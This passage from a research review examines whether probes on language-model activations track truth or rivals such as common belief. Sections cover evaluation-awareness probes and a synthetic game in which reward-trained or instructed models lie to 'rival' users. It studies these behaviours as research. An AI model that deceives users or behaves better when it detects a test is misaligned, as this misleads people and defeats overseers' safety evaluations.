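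CCS is less able to separate truth from common belief than a probe trained on labels, which at least fix the answers to the training questions. A few labelled examples where the two disagree can break the confound, but unlabelled examples cannot do this through the CCS loss, because truth and common belief both get a perfect score on them. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds robustness measures on CCS and interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth, but a low CCS loss is not evidence for that interpretation.

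Levinstein and Herrmann argue for a similar conclusion from probability theory. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1. If the proposition is "x is true and has property P", this gives

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

for any property P, and the same reasoning works for "x is true or has property P". Coherence under negation therefore cannot distinguish truth from "true and commonly believed".

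The equation is correct but does not quite describe what CCS tests. The second text in a contrast pair negates only x, while the equation requires the negation of "x and P(x)". The difference matters in a disagreement case, such as the false but popular claim about antibiotics.

| Candidate concept | "Antibiotics kill viruses" | "Antibiotics do not kill viruses" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
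| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True and in English | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no negation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A concept applied in the same way to both texts passes only if its two scores sum to 1. "True and P" passes only when the true text in every pair has property P, so a pair whose true text is not commonly believed rules out "true and commonly believed". This is a small advantage over labels on uncontroversial statements, which cannot rule it out. The concept can still pass if the probe treats the two texts differently and scores the second as 1 minus the first, as in Farquhar and colleagues' construction. Common belief alone passes even when the probe treats both texts the same way.

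### What the probes found in practice

These theorems prove that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting probes to linear ones rules out few bad probes when data are scarce. Schouten and Bloem (2025) note in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a dataset can easily contain fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. In that case, a linear probe can usually reach a loss near zero for any set of training answers that includes both "yes" and "no". The inductive bias of training then determines which of these probes it finds.

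Farquhar and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each experiment they added a distracting feature to the prompts and trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also ran two simpler methods, neither of which uses a consistency loss, on the differences h̃(x⁺) − h̃(x⁻). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters.

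In the first experiment, the task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues ended half the prompts, chosen at random, with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by their last word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The effect was weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL, and when the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answers.

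Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a direction that only registered "Banana" would give them equal scores and fail the consistency test. The network must have represented a combination of the word and the proposed answer that changes sign within the pair. That is a strange thing for a network to represent, and it shows that we can't assume real activations lack the arbitrary functions in the theorems.

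The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly assigned opinion of the review. On Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. T5-11B gave similar results, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions of her view before the effect was clear. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the proposed answer repeats the word Alice used, rather than track an opinion.

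In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. In the prompt's worked examples, she identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she was an anti-capitalist. Half the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, while most answers on other topics were right. PCA and k-means were mostly still accurate on the company texts, and so were all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is weaker evidence than the second experiment, but closer to the case of interest, because no word in the final question revealed Alice's answer.

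Levinstein and Herrmann found a different problem when they tried CCS on LLaMA-30b with plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, so the probe had learned to detect negation. At the eighth-to-last layer, the probe had found some other feature unrelated to truth.

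Normalisation was supposed to prevent this. It gives the two groups the same average activation, so a linear probe can't separate them completely on the training data. But the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer, so they could use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the methods they tried and accept that a better normalisation might help.

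### Why the largest feature usually wins

The two-coordinate network from the previous section helps explain these results. It represents truth and a rival concept as h = (a·t, c·b), with t and b equal to 1 or −1. If both concepts change sign under negation, the two texts in a pair have activations (a·t, c·b) and (−a·t, −c·b). Every direction θ then gives them opposite scores, so with β = 0 the consistency loss is zero for all directions and cannot be used to choose between them.

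PCA finds the direction along which the difference (2a·t, 2c·b) varies most. If the rival is independent of truth, as Alice's random opinions were, that direction is the axis of the larger feature. With a = 1 and c = 3, the probe matches the rival on every question and matches truth half the time. If the two concepts always coincide, PCA finds the direction (a, c), the same blend that the difference-in-means probe finds with labels.

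CCS seems to behave much the same way. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, only slightly above the 70.1% that Burns and colleagues got from PCA. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. Schouten and Bloem then trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each loss separately. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 random starting points.

| Training loss | Statements about cities | Film reviews |
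|---|---|---|
| Both losses (CCS) | 99% | 87% |
| Confidence only | 98% | 81% |
| Consistency only | 70% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which encodes the logic, contributes less than the confidence loss, which was supposed only to prevent answers of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem explain that the confidence loss rewards scores far from zero, which pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. They argue that a method should still measure consistency, but relative to the amount of variation, because a direction along which the activations barely vary is trivially consistent. Their version does this and performs about as well as CCS without depending on a random starting point.

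Newer tests on more realistic data show the same preference for large features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

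Canavan and colleagues also tested political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The claims' truth labels did not correlate with their political leaning labels. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method matched political leaning better than truth. The exceptions were ensembles, which combined the votes of many PCA directions, but they did not reliably fix the problem elsewhere.

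The same limitation affects a method that works on labels instead of activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. In a test of the method's limits, the paper defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than guessing. Searching for coherent labels can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but coherence gives no information about which concept the researcher wants.

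### Adding more logic

CCS uses only negation, and truth satisfies many other logical laws. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose extending the loss to any number of related statements. They call a set of scores coherent if some probability distribution could produce all of them at once. The loss is then the distance from a probe's scores to the nearest coherent set. For a statement and its negation, twice the squared distance is exactly the CCS consistency loss. With more statements, the loss also enforces laws such as

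P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1

These laws exclude some rivals. "Contains no negation" passes every contrast pair, but it gives a score of 1 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", which cannot both be true. A method that included pairs of incompatible statements like these could have ruled out the probe that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

Majority belief can fail too. Suppose three people consider two statements, A and B:

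| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each person's judgments are coherent. The majority also passes the negation test on all three statements, since two of the three people reject the negation of A, two reject the negation of B, and two accept the negation of "A and B". But the majority accepts A and B individually and rejects "A and B", so the left-hand side of the inequality is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The nearest coherent scores are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the loss is twice the squared distance to them, or 2/3, whereas a probe for truth would have none.

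This only helps with statements that people disagree about. If people's beliefs about different statements are independent and 80% of people believe each of four statements, only 41% believe the conjunction of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If 99% believe each statement, it takes 69 statements before most people no longer believe the conjunction. Ordinary truth datasets contain uncontroversial statements about cities and translations, so the training data would have to include more contentious claims. An unsupervised method can at least use such claims without labels.

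A consistency test cannot rule out a probe that tracks a slightly different version of common belief, the share of people who believe each statement, if every person is coherent. These shares are averages of coherent scores, so they satisfy every law of probability. In the example above, the nearest coherent scores are also the shares of the three people who believe each statement. The confidence loss would penalise the probe for scores far from 0 and 1, but it would equally penalise a probe that reported a network's uncertainty about the truth.

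The beliefs of a single coherent person are even harder to exclude. A physicist who believed in the luminiferous aether could reason from it without contradiction, accepting every conjunction of his beliefs and rejecting their negations. His beliefs would describe a possible world, though not ours. Coherence requires only that the scores describe some possible world or a weighted mixture of several, and every such world satisfies the laws equally well.

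There are eight ways to assign 0 or 1 to A, B and "A and B", and all eight pass the negation test. The law of conjunction removes four. The remaining four still include every combination of values for A and B, because the law only determines the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B. With n logically independent statements, 2^n assignments survive no matter how many logical laws we add. Logic can rule out a function that combines statements incorrectly, such as majority vote, but it can't determine whether antibiotics kill viruses.

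Levinstein and Herrmann likewise say that the full axioms of probability rule out some properties P but don't come close to isolating truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in powerful models, because such models can simulate other agents' beliefs, and the features that represent those beliefs would naturally be consistent. Real people's beliefs are often incoherent, which is some reason to doubt this prediction. But a network may well represent a simplified, more coherent version of a person, since nothing obvious in its training would make it reproduce every lapse in logic.

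Canavan and colleagues did not test consistency properties more sophisticated than those in CCS and one prompting method. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses more properties in a method for checking a model's reasoning. Besides negation, it requires solutions with the same final answer to receive the same value, and it adds a constraint between solutions with different answers. If this last constraint allows only one answer to be right, a probe that always favoured the most popular answer would satisfy all three conditions, even when that answer was wrong.

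### Listing the candidates

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a reply they attribute to Burns, that a network may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. They doubt the list would be short, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a network predict text from the internet. It is an empirical question how many of these a network represents consistently without a prompt that calls for them.

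Schouten and Bloem's method is one way to start such a list. It finds a set of directions and ranks them by how strongly the two texts in a pair contrast along each one. On COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first appeared to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as smiling at a man who had cut in line versus confronting him. It predicted the correct answers with only 53% accuracy. The second reached 70%, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

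A single prominent direction could be a blend of two concepts that coincide throughout the data, though it normally suggests that the data isolate one feature.

Even if the questions include cases where the concepts disagree, and the concepts appear as separate directions, someone still has to decide which direction represents truth. Schouten and Bloem recognised the second COPA direction by comparing it with the dataset's labels. Very few labels might be needed. With eight candidates, three labels would be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining. But the labels would have to be correct and apply to questions on which the candidates disagree.

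## Counterfactual inputs and datasets that cross the two concepts

Unlike consistency constraints, a few labelled examples on which truth and common belief differ give a truth probe and a belief probe different losses, so training can favour one over the other. How well this works depends on how common such examples are, how the researcher fits the probe, and what else changed when someone wrote the examples.

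### How a disagreement case changes the loss

Suppose a training set contains many inputs on which truth t and belief b agree, and a researcher adds one disagreement case, x*. The terms for the other inputs are still equal under both labellings, so they cancel:

L_t(s) − L_b(s) = ℓ(s(x*), t(x*)) − ℓ(s(x*), b(x*))

The right-hand side is zero only if the probe's score for x* fits both labels equally badly, as happens when the score is exactly at the cut-off. Otherwise, one of the two concepts now fits the data better than the other.

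In the two-coordinate network from earlier, h = (a·t, c·b), a true statement that people believe has the activation (a, c), and a true statement that they reject has (a, −c). A probe that scores both at 1 must satisfy two equations:

aθ₁ + cθ₂ = 1 and aθ₁ − cθ₂ = 1

Adding the equations gives θ₁ = 1/a, so θ₂ = 0. This is the pure truth probe, and it is the only solution however strongly the network represents belief. A real network has thousands of coordinates, so a single example would leave many other solutions.

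### Ten cases in ten thousand

If truth and common belief disagree on 10 of 10,000 examples, a probe that perfectly tracks common belief has 99.9% accuracy on truth, 0.1 percentage points below a perfect truth probe. Its AUROC is also 0.999 if half the agreement cases and half the disagreement cases are true. Most probes make more mistakes than this for unrelated reasons, so nobody would notice the difference in an overall score. A random 20% test split would contain two of the ten disagreement cases on average, and about 11% of the time it would contain none (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

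The simplest remedy is to score the disagreement cases separately, because the belief probe gets all of them wrong. Ten cases is still a small sample, since random guessing gets at least eight right about 5% of the time.

Researchers can also give the rare disagreement cases more weight in training. If each one counts 999 times, the ten together weigh as much as the other 9,990 examples, and the belief probe's weighted accuracy drops to 50%. But a mislabelled disagreement case also counts 999 times. Such mistakes are likely, because a labeller who shares the common belief about antibiotics will mark the statement true.

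Whether rare cases need extra weight depends on the fitting method. The table gives the score of a true statement that people reject, using the two-coordinate network with a = 1 and c = 3. Scores are rescaled so that a true statement that people believe scores 1. In the last column, the fit minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of θ.

| Share of disagreement cases | Difference in means | Least squares | Least squares with penalty |
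|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.1% | −0.80 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 10% | −0.76 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no noise and no penalty, least squares finds the truth probe from any number of disagreement cases. A modest penalty makes it ignore them if they are only one in a thousand examples. The difference in means does even worse. Its average true statement has a belief coordinate of c(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of disagreement cases, and this is zero only when ε is one half. A crossed dataset with the same number of examples in each cell therefore has a large practical advantage over a few added disagreement cases, because all three methods find the truth probe from it.

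### Edits, pairs and full cells

The easiest way to get a disagreement case or its partner is to edit a single input. For example, shortening "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" to "Antibiotics kill bacteria" produces a counterfactual input, because the edit makes the sentence true while people presumably still believe it.

The two versions also form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ as little as possible. Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the inputs share. In the two-coordinate network, the true version has the activation (a, c) and the false version has (−a, c), so the belief coordinate cancels and the difference is (2a, 0). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of this kind from earlier work to look for a model's representation of being tested. One text in a pair might begin "You are talking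 to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

Training a probe only on cases where the two concepts disagree would not separate them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* contains a dataset that reverses the usual relation between truth and following instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. Its two possible answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. This dataset is useful for testing a trained probe, but a probe trained on it alone could just as well learn to detect disobedience as truth. Training data also need "[13]" and "(11)", so that they include all four combinations of the two concepts.

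### Evaluation context crossed with benchmark format

Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) introduced a crossed dataset for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use ("deployment"). If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will overstate how safe it is. Earlier researchers had trained such probes by contrasting questions from published benchmarks with messages from real users. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, and users' messages rarely do, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format.

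The dataset has four cells:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots |

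The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts, with instructions to preserve each user's task and not to mention a test. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and only 113 for ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova selected 1,076 messages that matched the questions in length. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages, and a second probe on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

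| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Reformatted ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe clearly responded to format. It classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as evaluation and missed every MuTual line. Results at the other layers were very similar. As a control, DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without benchmark structure, and the standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluation. So neither formal language nor rewriting by itself explains the errors.

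A flaw in the first round of rewriting partly hid this result. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered the question it was supposed only to reformat, for instance by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the reformatted messages as evaluation when these answers were included, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them. Text at the end of a prompt may have had an especially large effect because the probe reads the last token.

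### Did the crossed probe learn about evaluation?

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells "successfully learns the underlying concept", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. The four-cell probe was tested on a random 20% of the same pool that supplied its training data, so its training and test examples share any confound in that pool. One confound is the source of the text. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, whether or not it was rewritten, and no evaluation prompt does, so the source alone identifies the label of every example in all four cells.

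The probe would not need to recognise ShareGPT, because a linear probe can add up several other cues. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote only the deployment prompts, so its phrasing could identify them. Among the casual prompts, the opening line of a dialogue probably looks quite different from a request to a chatbot. The MuTual lines are also shorter, since the length matching did not cover them.

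The perfect score on MuTual is itself suspicious. A benchmark item asks the model to reason about a dialogue, but Devbunova kept only the dialogue's first line, which gives little sign of a test, and describes this cell as an approximation. A probe that classifies all such lines as evaluation has more likely learned to recognize MuTual dialogues than to detect evaluation.

Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests that were not in the training data. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment, even though the prompts came from tests. The crossed probe therefore did no better than the standard one on the only unfamiliar sources in the experiment. This result is not decisive, because a harmful request can look just like a message from a real user.

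*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later asked open models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491, which is chance, on Devbunova's 5,733 crossed prompts. The best model reached only 0.622 on the crossed prompts. Nayan and colleagues accept that crossed training recovers a "genuine context signal". Their result also fits the suspicion about source, because a model that cannot tell which prompts are tests could still have activations that differ between ShareGPT and MuTual. But models' activations often contain information that their answers do not, so poor answers do not rule out a real signal.

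A stronger test would train on some benchmarks and some collections of user messages, then test on others. The concept itself would still be a problem, because Devbunova defines context as the purpose behind a prompt, and a tester and a user could send exactly the same message. The network would then compute the same activations, and no probe could tell the two apart. A probe can detect only textual signs of a test, and the researcher decides which signs count when choosing the examples.

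### Identical text in different framings

Source stops being a confound if the same task appears under both labels. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary deployment, and put the same task text after each. One test framing describes a trial watched by human supervisors. The deployment framings include a private chat, a request to a production system and an agent halfway through a job. Noël computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 pairings of a test framing with a deployment framing.

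If these directions all captured the concept of being tested, they should be nearly the same. Across ten models, directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The direction depended mostly on the wording of the framings and hardly on the tasks. A single task was enough to recover a framing pair's direction almost exactly.

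The comparison held the task fixed, but the framings differ in more than whether they describe a test. A framing about human supervisors also mentions transcripts and unusual behaviour, and one about an agent mentions a job and a waiting user. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation to a component common to all the directions, 39.9% to the particular test framing and 31.5% to the particular deployment framing. If the framing-specific components are independent, averaging over six framings on each side divides the variation from each by six. The common component then makes up about 70% of the average direction (27.3 / (27.3 + 6.7 + 5.3) ≈ 0.70). Varying the wording therefore helps, but averaging would not remove anything else that all six test framings have in common.

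The wording also affected conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Earlier studies of this question scored each model by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Noël computed this score for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the supervisor framing on the test side, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the deployment framing described an agent, −0.02 when it described a production system and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Over all 36 combinations of framings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. Two published studies report opposite trends, and both of their correlations lie within this range.

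Correlations over four models are normally very noisy, so Noël split the scoring examples in half and computed the slopes separately on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, so the trends produced by the wording are fairly stable. Some correlations were also positive and others negative in two further model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. More scoring examples would not solve the problem, because the differences between models depended much more on the framing than on the examples.

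The scoring examples were also confounded. One class consisted of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier that saw only which words each text contained separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Heidari and colleagues used minimal pairs to avoid a difference in source during training, but they too scored their probes on real user conversations against benchmark questions. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but format or source could explain much of this. Models could still have a representation of being tested, and Noël does not claim otherwise.

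### What an edit changes unnoticed

Even a one-word edit that targets a single concept also changes the sentence's rhythm, word frequencies and number of tokens. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for a model's answers. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, while a harmless paraphrase of one sentence changed 14.1%. The 14.9% is therefore little evidence of gender bias.

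They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens, since longer paraphrases have larger effects. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests in a reanalysis of an earlier medical study remained significant. Even against this baseline, changing the person's gender to female in a set of biographies reliably made Qwen3-32B less inclined to choose "professor" over "nurse", although it rarely changed the final answer. The baseline is too strict when the paraphrase also alters meaning.

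The same comparison would help with probes. If making a sentence false lowers the probe's truth score by 2 points, but paraphrasing edits of the same size typically move it by 1.8, the result provides little evidence that the probe detects truth.

Random side effects of rewriting are less harmful than consistent ones. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on using language models to grade answers, splits the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being graded, other unintended changes, and noise. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise but doesn't remove a side effect that occurs in every rewrite, such as DeepSeek-V3's phrasing in Devbunova's reformatted messages.

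*RATE* (2024) uses a second rewrite to cancel consistent side effects of rewriting when studying models that score text quality. To measure the effect of a positive tone, for example, one rewrites a negative text to be positive, rewrites the result to be negative again, and compares the two rewritten texts, which both carry the rewriter's habits. For Devbunova's data, the analogous step would be to have DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the benchmark questions as well. The side effects cancel only to the extent that they are the same in both directions.

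Even when the inputs are rewritten well, the design of the dataset can introduce new correlations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected true answers from a model in its usual role as an assistant and false ones from the same model playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, so the role instructions perfectly predicted whether an answer was true. To remove this confound, the researchers also placed both true and false answers after the conspiracy theorist's instructions. But the paper points out that truth is then negatively correlated with how likely the model is to give the answer, whether the character would agree with it, and whether it follows the instructions.

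### The third concept

A dataset can cross truth and belief perfectly and still confound them with something else. Four statements are enough to show this.

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Contains "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years | Yes | Yes | No |
| The continents have not been moving for millions of years | No | No | Yes |
| Antibiotics kill viruses | No | Yes | No |
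| Antibiotics do not kill viruses | Yes | No | Yes |

Every combination of truth and belief appears once, so belief doesn't help predict truth. But people believe exactly the statements without "not", so a probe trained here to detect belief could be detecting negation instead. Truth is also confounded, because a statement is true if it is about continents and lacks "not", or is about antibiotics and contains it. A linear probe could use this rule only if the network represented the combination. Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla represented a similarly odd combination of the word "Banana" and the proposed answer. Adding "Electrons are smaller than atoms" to the dataset breaks both confounds, though others remain.

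*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses what happens when edits randomise only some of the rival features. In a linear model with noiseless data, a maximum-margin classifier gives no weight to the randomised features and still relies on the others. Each feature's influence is the square of its strength, as in the two-coordinate network. Suppose truth, belief and a third concept, fluent wording, coincide in the training data and have influences of 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. A true, widely believed but clumsily worded statement scores 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the probe classifies it correctly. If the researcher then crosses truth with belief, the probe gives belief no weight, the score falls to 1 − 2 = −1, and the probe misclassifies the statement.

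Belief had been compensating for the clumsy wording, so removing the belief confound exposed the wording confound. The score of the worst case, a true, disbelieved and clumsily worded statement, still rises from 1 − 1.5 − 2 = −2.5 to 1 − 2 = −1. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group can never fall as edits cover more features, although accuracy on particular groups can. The edits need not cover every feature if truth outweighs all those that remain, but a researcher cannot check this without knowing what the remaining features are. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticizes the usual evaluations for confirming that a model avoids known shortcuts without showing that it uses the right feature.

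A third concept also makes labelling errors much more harmful. Suppose an edit makes a true statement false, but the label still says "true". If the edits have randomised belief, fluent wording is the only feature that reliably agrees with the wrong label, so a probe that fits every training example has to rely on it. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 training points reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. This result requires noiseless data in which the third concept is perfectly confounded with the label, and a penalty on the weights makes the probe less sensitive to bad edits. But the penalty can also make the probe ignore rare, correctly labelled examples in which the concepts disagree, as it did in the earlier table, so it doesn't replace checking the edits by hand.

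Crossing more concepts helps, but each additional one doubles the number of cells, so ten concepts would need 1,024. Medical researchers deal with factors they have not thought of by assigning treatments at random, so that age, diet and everything else balance out on average. Probe researchers can also assign a format or framing at random, because either can be applied to any text, though each framing still adds its own wording. They cannot randomly assign the truth of an ordinary statement such as "antibiotics kill viruses", because its truth depends on its subject and wording, and any other properties of these may correlate with truth. They can assign truth at random only in an artificial setting where they invent the facts.

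## Synthetic data and models in which the concepts are known

In synthetic data, the experimenter can set each fact at random, such as whether an access flag in the prompt is 1 or 0. Nothing else in the prompt then correlates with that value unless the experimenter arranges it. Examples in which two concepts disagree are very easy to produce, and their labels are certain because the experimenter chose the values. The experimenter can also make two concepts coincide in the probe's training data, then separate them in the test data to see which one the probe learned.

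### A secret bit and a random code

Each trial of Jayabahu's game starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. It states the secret bit, for example as the value of the access flag. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. A model that plays well gives an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. If the flag is 1, the labels are:

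| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to give | K | L |

The code matters because the probe reads the last token of the prompt, where the network is about to produce its answer. In a simpler version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself, so a probe that seems to follow the prescribed answer could instead be reading the upcoming token. Jayabahu draws new letters for every trial, which leaves the prescribed answer almost uncorrelated with whether the letter comes first or second in the alphabet. The code doesn't separate the prescribed answer from the model's actual answer. These differ only when the model makes a mistake, so if it plays perfectly, there is no way to tell which one a probe follows.

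On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe trained on either one is the same. On rival trials they are opposites, and swapping the labels changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer add up to 1.

At the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. If the activations had contained no information about the bit, the probe would have scored around 0.5.

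### Equal validation scores, opposite rankings

The ambiguity also appears without reward training. In the digit version of the game, Jayabahu instructed an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. Jayabahu took one wording as the reference and fitted a new probe on ally trials under each of the other 14. On rival trials, these probes had AUROCs for the truth between 0.080 and 1.000. A single probe fitted under the reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials.

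Anyone who looked only at the refitted probes would have seen truth appear to reverse between prompts, although the network's weights never changed. The refitted probe scored 0.080 under the most forceful wording, which told the model to apply the rule to every rival without exception, while the reference probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. These are the two probes described earlier that validation on ally trials could not distinguish. The model's rate of lying does not explain the low score, because under another wording it lied to rivals about as often (80.3% of the time, compared with 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

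### Fitting on allies and rivals together

Jayabahu's remedy is to fit the probe for the true bit on both kinds of trial, so that the training data contain cases where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies only | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
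| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could not have achieved this by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. If both take the values 1 and −1, with 1 for an ally, the true bit is their product. A linear score w₁ × (answer) + w₂ × (role) + β would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The two positive scores sum to 2β, and so do the two negative ones, so β would have to be both positive and negative. The activations must therefore contain something besides the answer and the role, such as the bit itself.

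The mixed probe is also not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. A reversal would give the two directions a cosine similarity of −1, but in Gemma-2-9B the similarity was 0.98 at layer 4 and 0.53 at the final layer, an angle of about 58 degrees.

Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the mixed probes trained on 700 examples and the ally-fitted probes on about 350, and no run gave both the same number. The results do show that a linear probe can recover the bit. The method also needs rival trials with correct labels, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have.

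### Is the probe reading a copy of the prompt?

The prompt states the secret bit, so the true bit equals the digit written in the prompt on every trial, whoever asks. Rival trials therefore cannot show whether a probe reads the true bit or the written digit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed probe was already perfect at layer 4 of 42, which is consistent with its reading a copy of the input.

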